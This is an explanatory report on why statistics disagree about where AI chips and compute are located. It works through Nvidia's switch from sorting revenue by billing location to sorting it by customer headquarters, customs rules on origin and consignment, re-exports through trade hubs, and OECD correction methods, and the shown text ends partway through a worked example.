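# Where AI compute and model access are located when intermediaries stand in between

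## What it means to say where AI compute is

AI compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, kept by the thousand in data centres that supply them with electricity and cooling. Some governments pay to bring data centres within their borders, and some restrict chip sales to rival countries. Both policies require figures on which countries have the chips.

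Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why officials focus on chips rather than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, whereas a chip is a physical object that its owner can keep away from other people, and a large installation draws so much power that outsiders can detect it. They add that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. That is fair for the amount of computing power but much less true of the country it is in, because several companies with addresses all over the world usually stand between the firm that makes a chip and the person who benefits from it.

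Intermediaries for AI chips include distributors, server builders, trading hubs, cloud operators and resellers. A figure for the chips a country "has" normally records only one address in the chain from manufacturer to user, and which one depends on who compiled the figure and what paperwork they had. Access to AI models also has intermediaries, including proxies, which relay a user's requests from an internet address somewhere else.

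### From the designer to the user

A server's supply chain starts with a chip designer such as Nvidia, which sells the finished chips but has them made at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is usually TSMC's, in Taiwan. Sastry and colleagues point out that a handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the supply of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so there are few places to look in this part of the supply chain.

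After that, more kinds of company become involved. A server builder mounts the chips, often eight to a machine, alongside ordinary processors, memory and networking. A distributor buys servers in bulk and resells them, and may never touch the goods. It may also offer credit or handle the export paperwork. A data-centre owner supplies the building, the grid connection and the cooling. A cloud operator installs the servers there and rents them out by the hour or on multi-year contracts. The tenant is the company that rents this capacity and decides what runs on it. The end user is the person or organisation that finally uses the compute or the model.

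Who counts as the end user depends on what the chips are used for. Sastry and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into development, when a company trains the model, and deployment, when people use it. During training, the tenant is its own end user. When the same chips run the model for the public, the end users may be millions of people in countries where the tenant has no office.

One company can fill several of these roles. Google designs chips, owns data centres, runs a cloud business and trains models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) uses "compute provider" for any firm that makes computing power available for AI, including firms that mostly supply themselves, so that an AI company could not avoid a rule by calling its usage internal. One cloud operator may also rent computing power from another and rent it out to a third party. The servers may legally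 belong to a company that does none of the work above, such as a leasing firm or a shell company set up to borrow the money to buy them.

### Six answers to "where"

The site is the country where the chips physically run. It determines jurisdiction over the hardware, so that country's courts, inspectors and tax office can reach the machines, as can its electricity grid operator. The billing location is the country to which the seller addresses the invoice. It is only a rough guide to who pays, because a large group may route all its purchasing through one subsidiary.

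The owner is the company that holds title to the chips and may sell them, move them or pledge them against a loan. Its registered address can be in a place with no data centres, so analysts often trace the shareholdings up to the ultimate parent company and treat the group as belonging to the country where that parent has its headquarters. The parent can give the owner orders, and the parent's home government can put pressure on the parent.

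The tenant's country best shows which country's companies are gaining the ability to build advanced AI, and the end user's country shows who benefits from the output.

These answers differ often enough that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps separate datasets for them. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* treats how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it as different questions, each with its own effect on how AI develops. According to the documentation for its *Data on AI Chip Owners*, the dataset tracks ownership, not usage, and most developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) do not own the chips they train and run their models on. A table of chip owners therefore does not reliably show who is building those models.

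The "users" in Epoch's other dataset are five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes the quantity as the compute that developers use for research, training and inference (running a finished model). In the terms above, that is compute by tenant, or by owner where a developer runs its own machines. The dataset doesn't take into account the countries of end users, such as someone in Lagos asking a chatbot for a recipe.

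### Owning the chips and controlling them

Unlike legal ownership, which is a matter of title, practical control is the ability to run or stop the machines and to choose what they run. Several parties usually have it at once, and none of the six answers directly shows who can switch the machines off.

The cloud operator has the most immediate control, since it can close a customer's account. Heim and colleagues base their proposal for regulating AI on this power. They want compute providers to secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, enforce rules by cutting off access. The data-centre owner can cut the power, and the government at the site can order either company to act. The legal owner may be a holding company with no engineers or passwords. It can go to court over its property, but that takes much longer.

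The tenant, by contrast, chooses the workload, and the operator has only limited information about it. Heim and colleagues note that providers have billing information and basic technical data on how their hardware is used. They think this is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the job used. But a provider can't tell what data went into the training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, unless it can look at the customer's own code and data. The tenant can also keep the results. A trained model is a set of files, and once the tenant has copied them elsewhere, the operator can't get them back by shutting down the servers.

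People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about where compute "is" because they need the answer for different purposes. Heim and colleagues give more weight to the legal entity that owns and operates data centres than to the buildings' physical location. This makes sense for their purpose, since a duty to keep records has to fall on a company. A government worried about seizure, sabotage or a power cut would first consider where the building is.

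### The customs terms

Trade statistics come from border paperwork and use their own terms for location. The country of origin is where a good was made or last substantially transformed. The country of consignment is where the good was dispatched from, and that country may only have handled it. The port of entry is the customs point where the good crosses the border, which may be far from the destination.

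American data show how far apart the last two points can be. The U.S. Census Bureau's *State/Port Imports* lists the state of destination, the port of unlading (where the cargo comes off the ship or plane) and the port of entry separately. Even the state of destination may not be where the goods end up. Statistics Netherlands' *Interpretation of United States regional trade data* (2019) gives the example of goods that land at the Port of New York and New Jersey, go to a distribution centre in New Jersey and are then sold to shoppers in Pennsylvania. They count as New Jersey's imports because the statistics treat the distribution centre as the destination.

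Re-exports are goods that a country imports and then exports again essentially unchanged. Goods in transit pass through a country without entering its customs territory, or enter it only temporarily. According to the OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026), official statistics include re-exports in a country's total exports but leave out transshipments, its term for goods that pass through. Most countries' data make it hard to distinguish re-exports from exports of their own products. Only about 30% of countries report the value and destination of their re-exports, and around 20% report the origin as well.

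Mirror data are two countries' separate records of the same trade flow. Sometimes one record replaces the other, as when the U.S. Census Bureau uses Canada's import figures instead of its own count of exports to Canada. More often, analysts compare the two and find that they don't match. The OECD explains that this can happen even when both countries follow the rules. Under the United Nations manual on goods trade, importers record the country of origin and exporters record the last known destination. So if one country makes a good, a second re-exports it and a third receives it, the second records an export to the third, but the third records an import from the first. The valuations also differ, because import values include insurance and freight and export values do not.

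A new edition of the manual may narrow this gap in time. The UN Statistical Commission adopted it in March 2026 (*Report on the fifty-seventh session*, 2026). The draft outlined in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Towards the new IMTS* (2025) recommended that countries record the country of consignment for imports as a second entry alongside the country of origin. It also encouraged them to record the origin of re-exports, and included a separate chapter on mismatches between trading partners' figures. But encouragement is weaker than a recommendation, and national offices still have to collect the data.

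### Counting chips that differ

Place is only half of a figure such as "country X has so many chips". The chips themselves vary widely in power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated performance. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia brought out in 2022. You and Owen (2024), in *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips*, made the conversion with tensor-FP16 FLOP/s, the number of operations per second that a chip can perform on 16-bit numbers in the circuits it reserves for AI arithmetic. The formula is short:

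H100e = number of chips × (rated performance of the chip ÷ rated performance of an H100)

A thousand chips, each rated at 2.5 times an H100, count as 2,500 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a world total of more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate that this hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice New York City's consumption.

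The unit doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100 because it has the same 16-bit rating, even though it has considerably more memory, which helps when running large models. The rating also doesn't show whether a chip is in use, or even plugged in. Customs offices record dollars, weights and product codes rather than H100e, so anyone who starts from trade data has to assume a price per server to estimate the number of chips.

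### A thousand invented chips

Suppose a foundry in Taiwan makes 1,000 chips for an American designer. The designer sells them to an American server builder, which mounts them in 125 servers at its plant in the United States. The builder sells the servers to a distributor for $40 million and sends the invoice to the distributor's office in Singapore. The servers fly directly to Malaysia, where a local cloud operator installs and runs them. The distributor transfers title to a Cayman Islands holding company owned by an investment group headquartered in Japan. A Chinese firm rents all 1,000 chips and uses them to run a chatbot for customers in Brazil.

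Everyone in this story files honest paperwork. The chips then count toward the following countries:

| Statistic | Country |
|---|---|
| Chip designer's sales, by billing location | United States |
| Taiwan's exports of chips | United States |
| Server builder's sales, by billing location | Singapore |
| US exports of servers, by destination | Malaysia |
| Malaysia's imports, by country of origin | United States or Taiwan |
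| Malaysia's imports, by country of consignment | United States |
| Installed chips, by site | Malaysia |
| Installed chips, by registered owner | Cayman Islands |
| Installed chips, by owner's ultimate parent | Japan |
| Installed chips, by tenant | China |
| Installed chips, by end user | Brazil |

One of the eleven rows places these chips in China. Three or four place them in the United States, more than in any other country, although none of the chips stayed there. The count is uncertain because one row depends on whether Malaysian customs officers regard putting chips into a server as a substantial transformation. If they don't, the origin is Taiwan, and the mirror data look alarming because American records list $40 million of servers going to Malaysia, while Malaysian records list no such servers from the United States.

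Singapore's goods-trade statistics do not include the servers, because they never crossed its border. The records change if the distributor brings the servers into its own Singapore warehouse, clears them through customs and sends them on a week later, even though the chips end up in the same racks. Singapore then records an import and a re-export, and Malaysia records Singapore as the country of consignment. The American exporter, if it knows of no later stop, declares Singapore as the destination. Anyone who adds up the world's exports counts the same 125 servers twice. If the crates had only changed planes at the airport, Singapore would have recorded nothing.

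### Three causes of error

The simplest mistake is to use a statistic that measures something else. The server builder's Singapore figure correctly records where the invoice went, but a reader who takes it for the servers' location is wrong. The builder shipped the servers to Malaysia and could easily sort the same sales by delivery address. Much of the disagreement in mirror data also arises because each office correctly reports something different. Choosing a better statistic, or just labeling it more carefully, fixes this kind of error.

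Sometimes re-sorting theData won't help, because the record covers only the first buyer. The builder doesn't know that a Chinese firm is renting the machines. Each party in a chain like this tends to know little beyond its own customer. The distributor knows the Cayman company, the cloud operator knows the tenant, and probably only the tenant knows about Brazil. A useful test for distinguishing this cause from the previous one is whether the record keepers could answer the better question if asked. If they could, the statistic is the wrong one to use. Otherwise, somebody has to collect new information from companies further down the chain, which have commercial reasons to keep their customer lists private.

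Someone may also misreport. The distributor might tell the builder that a Malaysian university will use the servers when it has already promised them to the Chinese firm. Carelessness can also produce wrong entries. Canada requires importers to name the American port their goods left from, but the U.S. Census Bureau says Canada does only limited checks on that entry, so wrong answers get into the figures for exports to Canada. Evidence from outside the paperwork, such as a site inspection, helps against false entries. A new label or a longer questionnaire is not much use, because a person who gave a false answer once can give it again.

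A gap between two figures does not show which of these causes produced it. In the example of the invented chips, the mirror data had a $40 million gap even though nobody lied, so it makes sense to work out how much of a discrepancy the definitions can explain before suspecting false reporting. This is fairly easy when a company publishes its sales under two definitions. The first case is Nvidia's sales by country, before and after it changed its method.

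## Nvidia's sales by country, before and after a change of method

Nvidia's accounts include a table of revenue by country. People often start with this table when they want to know where AI chips are, because Nvidia sells so many of them. The table covers everything Nvidia sells, including gaming cards, but most of the revenue comes from data-centre products.

Nvidia used to assign each sale to the customer's billing location. In the third quarter of its fiscal 2026, which ended on 26 October 2025, it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters. American accounting rules allow either method, as long as the company discloses which one it uses. Nvidia explained in *Segment Information*, a note to its fiscal 2026 accounts, that it considers headquarters "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". It also recalculated the two previous years, so readers can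 compare the methods on the same sales.

These are the two versions for fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, in billions of dollars:

| Country | By billing location | By customer's headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | no separate line | see "Other" |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
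| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 | −27.2, with Singapore |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 0 |

### Invoices addressed to Singapore

Singapore is Nvidia's second-largest market by billing location, ahead of Taiwan and China, but very little of the hardware went there. Many customers used offices in Singapore to handle invoices for data centres elsewhere.

Nvidia billed about 22% of its revenue to Singapore in the quarter to October 2024, and 18%, or $23.7 billion, over fiscal 2025. Singapore's government said in February 2025 that goods physically delivered there accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. One percent of fiscal 2025 revenue is $1.3 billion, so at least $22 billion of the revenue billed to Singapore that year was for goods delivered elsewhere.

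Nvidia gave much the same explanation in August 2025. It said that it almost always ships Singapore-billed goods to other countries, and that US-based customers accounted for 99% of its Singapore-billed revenue from export-controlled data-centre computing products (Fortune, 2025).

Nvidia's new table lists sales by the location of customers' headquarters. This avoids the Singapore problem but still doesn't show where the chips are. Listing sales by delivery address would have cleared up the confusion.

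### How much revenue changed country

The two versions for fiscal 2025 put a floor under the amount of revenue that Nvidia reassigned. Every dollar that changes country reduces one line and increases another, so it appears twice in the sum of the differences:

minimum reassigned = ½ × sum over countries of |revenue by headquarters − revenue by billing location|

The three lines that grew gained about $27 billion in total, or 21% of the year's revenue, and Singapore and "Other" together lost the same amount. The new version has no separate line for Singapore, but this doesn't change the combined loss, because any revenue from companies headquartered there is included in the remaining $4.4 billion.

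The discrepancy between the two methods was growing. For fiscal 2024, Nvidia's recalculation raised revenue from the United States from $27.0 billion under the billing method to $31.5 billion, from Taiwan from $13.4 billion to $14.9 billion, and from China from $10.3 billion to $12.3 billion. It lowered revenue from all other countries from $10.2 billion to $2.1 billion. The recalculation moved at least $8.1 billion, or 13% of that year's revenue, to a different country.

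The method also affects growth rates. Revenue from China rose 66% between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025 by billing location, but it doubled by headquarters. It is even easier to mix the two methods by mistake. Comparing the $17.1 billion that Nvidia originally reported for China in fiscal 2025 with the $19.7 billion it reported for fiscal 2026 makes sales appear to have risen 15%, when they fell 21% by headquarters in both years.

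The $27 billion is a minimum because sales that move in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If Nvidia moved $5 billion from the American line to the Chinese one and another $5 billion the other way, $10 billion would change country without changing either total. The fiscal 2025 totals are compatible with any amount from $27 billion to $122 billion. The maximum is $122 billion because the two American figures add up to $8 billion more than total revenue, so at least $8 billion was American under both methods.

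The totals also don't show which sales moved from one country to another. The table below gives two invented sets of movements, in billions of dollars, each of which turns the billing figures for fiscal 2025 exactly into the headquarters figures.

| Movement | If Chinese companies were billed in Singapore | If Chinese companies were billed in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore to United States | 16.2 | 23.7 |
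| Singapore to China | 7.5 | 0 |
| United States to China | 0 | 7.5 |
| Other to Taiwan | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Other to China | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total reassigned | 27.2 | 34.7 |

An export-control official would care whether it is closer to the truth that Chinese companies' offices in Singapore were billed for $7.5 billion of Nvidia products in a year, or that Chinese companies were billed at American addresses and every Singapore invoice belonged to an American company.

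Nvidia's 99% figure might seem to settle this in favour of the American addresses, but I would not carry it back to fiscal 2025.

The statement came after new US rules in April 2025 effectively barred Chinese companies from buying these chips. In fiscal 2025 they could still legally buy versions Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules, and their offices in Singapore may have done so.

### Sales to server builders

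The new table assigns sales by the headquarters of the company that buys from Nvidia, which Nvidia calls a direct customer. Direct customers include distributors, server builders and system integrators, as well as some cloud operators and AI developers. The headquarters of indirect customers, which get Nvidia's products through a direct customer, do not affect the table. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may both be somewhere other than the direct customer's headquarters.

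Nvidia's part of a server sale counts as Taiwanese if a Taiwanese company builds the servers for an American cloud operator's data centre in Iowa, and as American if a Texan company builds them for a Norwegian company. Sorting Nvidia's invoices differently would only partly help, because the builder may buy chips before it knows which customer will get them.

Nvidia has published one estimate of the size of this effect. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of its revenue in fiscal 2026, and Nvidia attributed 76% of the data-centre portion to end customers based in the United States and Europe. It doesn't give the size of that portion, but even if it were the full $42.3 billion, at most about $32 billion would be attributable to American and European end customers and about $10 billion to end customers elsewhere, including Taiwan. Because the estimate combines the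 United States and Europe, it can't be used to correct the figure for the United States alone.

There is no such estimate for server builders headquartered in the United States, though Nvidia's sales to customers headquartered there are much larger, at $149.6 billion. Some of Nvidia's other disclosures show that a few companies account for much of that total. One direct customer accounted for 22% of revenue in fiscal 2026, or about $47 billion. That customer must be headquartered in the United States, because $47 billion is more than the total for Taiwan and more than twice the total for China.

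Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to April 2026 lists three direct customers that account for 21%, 17% and 16% of revenue. All Taiwanese customers together account for less than 15%, and all Chinese ones for less than 6%, so the three are American, assuming that Nvidia identifies customers the same way in both sets of figures. They bought about $44 billion of products in three months, more than two-thirds of the sales it reports for the United States. Nvidia doesn't name them. If they are cloud operators, the chips may be in any country where they have data centres, and if they are server builders, the chips may belong to somebody else.

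This makes it hard to interpret the rise in the American share, from 59% of revenue in fiscal 2025 to 69% in fiscal 2026 and 78% in the quarter to April 2026. Nvidia attributed the increases in American revenue through fiscal 2026 mainly to higher US-based demand for computing and networking products, and that surely explains much of the rise. But the share would also rise if a cloud operator replaced a Taiwanese server builder with an American one and put the same machines in the same building.

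The April report has no new estimate for Taiwan's end customers. Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Three direct customers made up 14%, 11% and 11% of it, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026), which reviewed the November accounts. Libnanews cautions that these buyers are not necessarily the three largest operators of the equipment, and that the equipment may not be where a buyer has its head office. Purchases were less concentrated than in the spring, but three companies still accounted for over a third of revenue.

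### How much of the demand is Chinese

Nvidia's sales figure for China covers sales to companies headquartered in China or Hong Kong, wherever the goods went. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent from a foreign cloud operator and chips that a foreign buyer passes on to China.

The China line also covers more than AI chips. In the quarter to April 2026 it came to $4.6 billion, down from $9.7 billion a year earlier. Nvidia shipped no Hopper-generation data-centre products to China in that quarter, compared with $4.6 billion worth a year earlier. Without those shipments, the earlier figure would have been about $5.1 billion, so the rest of the line shrank only a little. This subtraction is approximate because the Hopper figure counts goods shipped to China, while the line counts sales to customers headquartered there. Nvidia doesn't break down the remainder, which might be gaming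 cards, networking equipment or products that Chinese companies use abroad.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said several times that the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips has fallen to zero. His claim is compatible with $4.6 billion of quarterly revenue from Chinese companies because he was referring to a narrower set of products and assigned them to countries differently.

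Culper Research, a New York firm, disputes the claim on other grounds. In May 2026 it estimated that Chinese demand still drove over 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2026. Culper is a short seller that had bet against Nvidia's shares, so it would profit if its report lowered their price. Maher (2026), in *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA*, treats this as a reason to weigh each piece of evidence separately, and notes that much of it comes from court documents and company filings that anyone can check.

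Nvidia's compute revenue for the year, which excludes networking, was $162.4 billion, so 20% is about $32 billion. Culper counts as Chinese demand both chips that intermediaries illegally diverted to China and chips in Southeast Asia that Chinese companies rent. The diverted chips would be in China but the rented ones are not, so the 20% estimates Chinese demand rather than the share of chips located in China.

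Culper's evidence consists of trade records, company filings and interviews, including some with former Nvidia employees. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp* reproduces the summary and introduction, which contain no calculation that arrives at 20%, and the dollar amounts in them don't add up to that share either. The largest amount is $4.6 billion of imports between December 2024 and January 2026 by a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud operator, mostly from the server builder Aivres. The second largest is $2.5 billion of servers in an American smuggling indictment. With some smaller shipments, the total is a little over $7 billion. It would still be under $12 billion if it included the full cost of a $4.3 billion Malaysian data centre that Culper connects to Megaspeed.

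Even those sums are too high, because they are prices for whole servers, which include other firms' parts and the builder's margin, and because some of the sales took place before fiscal 2026 began. The size of the smuggling case is also uncertain. In a letter to Nvidia on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren put the value of the diverted servers in the same indictment at about $510 million.

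The remaining support for the 20% figure comes from other people's estimates. One former director-level employee told Culper that 20% to 40% of the data-centre business remained Chinese in practice after April 2025. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, estimated in mid-2025 that at least 25% of Nvidia's chips and as much as 40% of its revenue reflected Chinese demand. Wells Fargo cited Nvidia's own earlier statement that China made up 20–25% of data-centre revenue, which Culper presents as a measure of business before the restrictions. These percentages look similar partly because their different denominators are easy to overlook. Twenty percent of compute revenue is $32 billion, and 40% of data-centre revenue is $77 billion.

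Culper makes a good case that Chinese demand was well above zero, but a much weaker one for 20%. Nvidia's country table can't settle whether the 20% figure is right. Even if the entire Chinese line of $19.7 billion were compute, reaching 20% would require another $13 billion from customers headquartered elsewhere, and the American line could easily contain that much. Maher assumes that the American line includes Nvidia's sales to Aivres, since Aivres is in California. But Aivres has a Chinese parent, and Nvidia's note has no rule on whether a subsidiary counts by its own headquarters or its parent's.

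Nvidia had denied large-scale diversion before Culper published. Huang told Bloomberg in November 2025 that the company had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion". His statement addresses the smuggling allegation but not the part of Culper's estimate that covers legal rentals, in which the chips stay in the data centre Nvidia would be inspecting. In the letter dated 1 June 2026, Warren asked Nvidia which records its board's audit committee had received to support such statements. In November 2026, NDTV Profit (2026) still described Culper's allegations as a short seller's claims that do not in themselves establish wrongdoing.

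### Restating the totals

Economists have dealt with a similar problem in statistics on international investment. Official figures assign a share or bond to the country where its issuer is legally resident. Many large companies raise money through subsidiaries or shell companies in tax havens, so the figures may show an American pension fund's investment in a Chinese internet company as an investment in the Cayman Islands.

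Coppola, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Redrawing the Map of Global Capital Flows*, restated these figures by nationality, meaning the country of the issuer's ultimate parent. They first matched the issuers of traded securities to their parents. Then they used detailed data on what investment funds hold to work out, for example, what share of American holdings in the Cayman Islands was really in Chinese companies. Finally they applied those shares to the official totals:

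holdings in country B, by nationality = sum over countries A of (official holdings in A × share of those holdings whose issuer has its parent in B)

Before the corrections, official American statistics understated US investment in Chinese companies by nearly $600 billion, and official figures overstated China's net creditor position towards the rest of the world by about 50%.

Nvidia's switch from billing location to headquarters resembles this move from residence to nationality. The economists, however, published a method for converting one set of totals into the other, while Nvidia published only the totals. The economists' task was also easier in one respect, because a security has an identification number and a known issuer, whose ownership can usually be traced through company filings. Finding the end customer for a chip requires tracing it through a series of private sales.

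The same formula would work for chips if the shares were available. It would multiply the revenue from each headquarters country by the share that its companies pass on to each destination, giving revenue by end customer's country. Nvidia's 76% for Taiwan is one such share, but it combines two destinations.

A better disclosure would be a single table that breaks down revenue by all four locations: where Nvidia sent the invoice, where it shipped the goods, where the direct customer has its headquarters and where the end customer is. Each row would show the revenue for one combination, such as "billed in Singapore, shipped to Malaysia, American headquarters, Malaysian end customer". Readers could add up the rows to get either of Nvidia's published versions, and could see whether the Chinese companies in the fiscal 2025 figures had been billed in Singapore or in the United States.

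Nvidia should be able to fill in the first three columns from its invoices and shipping records. It would need reports from server builders and distributors to identify the end customer, and an "unknown" category for chips those companies haven't yet sold. It would also have to decide whether the end customer is a cloud operator or the operator's tenant. In the example of the 1,000 hypothetical chips, the sales would be counted under Malaysia if it chose the operator and under China if it chose the tenant.

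The main objection to publishing a detailed table is confidentiality. When three buyers make up more than half of a quarter's revenue, the table would nearly reveal their individual orders. Statistical offices often face this problem, and they merge small categories or withhold figures that one or two companies dominate. Nvidia could do the same, publish the table a year late, or give the full version only to a government agency.

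The shipping column has the advantage that outsiders can partly check it against customs records.

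## Trade statistics for goods that pass through hubs and ports

Customs offices record goods when they cross a border, so hardware that Nvidia billed to Singapore but shipped straight to another country does not appear in Singapore's goods-trade statistics. Statisticians call it merchanting when a company buys goods abroad and resells them without bringing them home, and the IMF notes that customs data generally omit such changes of ownership.

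Customs records therefore avoid the problem with billing locations, but they have a different problem when goods do land in a hub, clear customs there and leave again.

### Origin, consignment and last known destination

Suppose a factory in Taiwan sells $10 million of servers to a distributor in Hong Kong. The distributor clears them through customs, stores them for a week and sells them to a company in India at the same price.

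India's customs office records Taiwan as the country of origin because nobody in Hong Kong changed the servers. If it also records a country of consignment, that is Hong Kong. UN Comtrade's *What is 2nd partner?* explains that the country of consignment is normally the one that dispatched the goods. But if the goods enter another country on the way and somebody there sells them or otherwise changes their legal status, that country becomes the country of consignment instead. If the servers had only changed planes in Hong Kong, the country of consignment would have been Taiwan.

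The Taiwanese factory has to declare the last known destination. SESRIC (2017), a statistical centre of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, defines this as the last country to which the goods are to go, as far as anyone knows at the time of export, regardless of any sales on the way. So a factory that has heard about the Indian buyer should declare India, even though its own customer is in Hong Kong. If the distributor is still looking for a buyer, the factory declares Hong Kong. In that second case, the records look like this:

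| Trade | Exporter's record | Importer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Hong Kong | $10 million | $10 million |
| Hong Kong to India | $10 million | 0 |
| Taiwan to India | 0 | $10 million |

All three customs offices have followed the rules, and two of the three rows disagree completely.

The rules for imports and exports differ because they serve different purposes. The 2010 edition of the UN manual, quoted by UN Comtrade, states that no single method is ideal and recommends recording imports by country of origin because trade policy depends on it. Tariffs and quotas usually depend on where goods were made, whatever route they took. An exporting country can't use the same rule because it would list itself as the partner.

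The 2010 manual already recommended that importing countries record the country of consignment alongside the country of origin. The draft that the Australian Bureau of Statistics outlined encourages countries to record the origin of re-exports, which would probably help more for goods like these servers. Hong Kong's export record would then list Taiwan as the origin as well as India as the destination, and analysts could match it with India's import record.

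Recording both the country of origin and the country of consignment for imports also helps. According to Eurostat's *Partner Country attribution*, 80% of the Chinese-made goods that France imported in 2006 were consigned from China, 17% from Hong Kong and 3% from other places. Data on origin alone would not have shown Hong Kong's part in this trade, and data on consignment alone would have attributed a fifth of the goods to Hong Kong or other places instead of China.

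### Hong Kong and Rotterdam

Re-exports make up about 90% of Hong Kong's exports, according to the OECD. In 2024 most of them originated in mainland China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and the main destinations included mainland China, the United States, Vietnam and India. Because Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, chips that go from Shenzhen to a Hong Kong warehouse and back add to China's exports, Hong Kong's imports and exports, and potentially China's imports.

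Hubs have a large effect on chip statistics. World Trade Atlas' *The Hardware Behind AI Has Several Centers* (2026) reports that Hong Kong imported $219 billion of integrated circuits in 2024, more than mainland China's $200 billion, although Hong Kong has few factories that could use them. World exports of integrated circuits came to $968 billion. Miller's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, gives total semiconductor sales for the same year as $627 billion. Trade was thus about one and a half times sales, even though many chips never leave the country that makes them. This is partly because of hubs and partly because chips often cross one border for packaging, in which a factory encases the finished silicon and adds its connections, and another border afterwards.

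Hubs also change the price of goods. Traders in Hong Kong match buyers with suppliers, check quality and arrange transport, and they charge for these services. *The Rising Role of Re-exporting Hubs in Global Value Chains* (Jones, Kobza and colleagues, 2020) reports that re-exports of Chinese goods were equal to 47% of Hong Kong's GDP in 1998, and that the markup on them was equal to 12% of GDP. About a quarter of the recorded value of those re-exports had therefore been added in Hong Kong. Some of the markup may have been tax planning, since a higher markup would let a company book more of its profit in Hong Kong. The paper cites evidence that markups were higher on goods going to countries with high corporate taxes.

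The Netherlands has a different version of the problem, which statisticians call the Rotterdam effect after the port. A server shipped from Taiwan to Frankfurt through Rotterdam can clear customs in the Netherlands or Germany. If the importer clears it in Rotterdam, the Netherlands records an import from Taiwan and then an export to Germany. Statistics on trade within the European Union classify imports by country of consignment, so Germany records an import from the Netherlands. If the server instead travels to Germany under customs seal and the importer clears it there, the Netherlands records nothing and Germany records an import from Taiwan.

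The first route overstates Dutch imports of servers and makes Germany look dependent on a Dutch supplier. Comparing the Dutch and German records wouldn't reveal this, because they agree. Trade between Taiwan and the European Union as a whole is recorded correctly on either route, so the bloc's total is safer to use than a single member's figure. Statistics Netherlands also separates goods that a Dutch company owned for a while from goods that only passed through under foreign ownership, so users who know about this distinction can remove some of the distortion.

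### How the OECD reassigns re-exports

The OECD publishes corrected trade figures in its Balanced International Merchandise Trade Statistics, which cover around 200 economies and over 5,500 products, currently up to 2024. OECD statisticians first make the records comparable, for example by removing insurance and freight from import values and assigning trade with an unspecified partner to the most likely country. They then adjust for re-exports with one of three methods, depending on what data are available for the hub.

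1. If the hub reports the value, origin and destination of its re-exports, the OECD reassigns them directly to the countries of origin.
2. If the hub reports only the value and destination, the OECD infers the most likely origin from the pattern of trade.
3. If the hub doesn't report re-exports, the OECD looks for what it calls "symmetric asymmetries", such as the two matching gaps in the table above. It infers both the value and the origin from them, particularly for large hubs such as Singapore and the Netherlands.

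Even after this, the exporter's and importer's records rarely match exactly. According to the abstract of the OECD's technical paper, a mechanical procedure then reconciles them using a measure of how well each country reports its trade.

The OECD publishes two versions of the result. The first includes re-exports, so it counts some goods twice, once when they leave the producer and again when they leave the hub. The second removes re-exported goods from the flow between the producer and the hub, so they count only once. The second version is better for estimating where hardware ended up, and the first is better for measuring how much business a port handles.

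The OECD identified $905 billion of re-exports in 2024, or 4.0% of world goods exports, up from 1.5% in 1995. Some of that increase must come from better detection, since the OECD says it can identify a growing share of re-exports as countries supply more data.

Correcting for re-exports can change trade figures considerably. In 2024, the American figure for chip exports to Mexico was about $10.2 billion higher than Mexico's figure for chip imports from the United States. Many of these chips were made in other countries and only passed through the United States. American customs recorded them as exports to Mexico, while Mexico recorded them under the countries that made them.

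This probably explains most of a disagreement between two other sources. Miller writes that Mexico imports 60% of its chips from the United States, while World Trade Atlas puts the American share at 9.7% of $24.3 billion. The $10.2 billion gap equals 42% of Mexico's chip imports. Miller takes the flow mainly as evidence that American firms send their chips to Mexico for packaging. They do, but if the OECD is right about the re-exports, those shipments are a smaller part of the trade than his percentage suggests.

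The United States and Canada avoid such gaps because each has used the other's import statistics in place of its own export statistics since 1990, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. But this leaves no second record to check the figures against.

### A worked example

When a hub reports the value and destination of its re-exports but not their origin, the simplest way to fill the gap is to assume that everything it sends on has the same mix of origins as everything it brings in:

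amount reassigned from supplier to buyer = hub's re-exports to the buyer × (hub's imports from the supplier ÷ hub's total imports)

A hypothetical hub imports $60 million of computer equipment from Taiwan and $40 million from South Korea. It keeps $20 million for its own use and re-exports $50 million to India and $30 million to Vietnam. It also makes $10 million of equipment and exports all of it to India. Re-exports are therefore 89% of its exports, a share similar to Hong Kong's.

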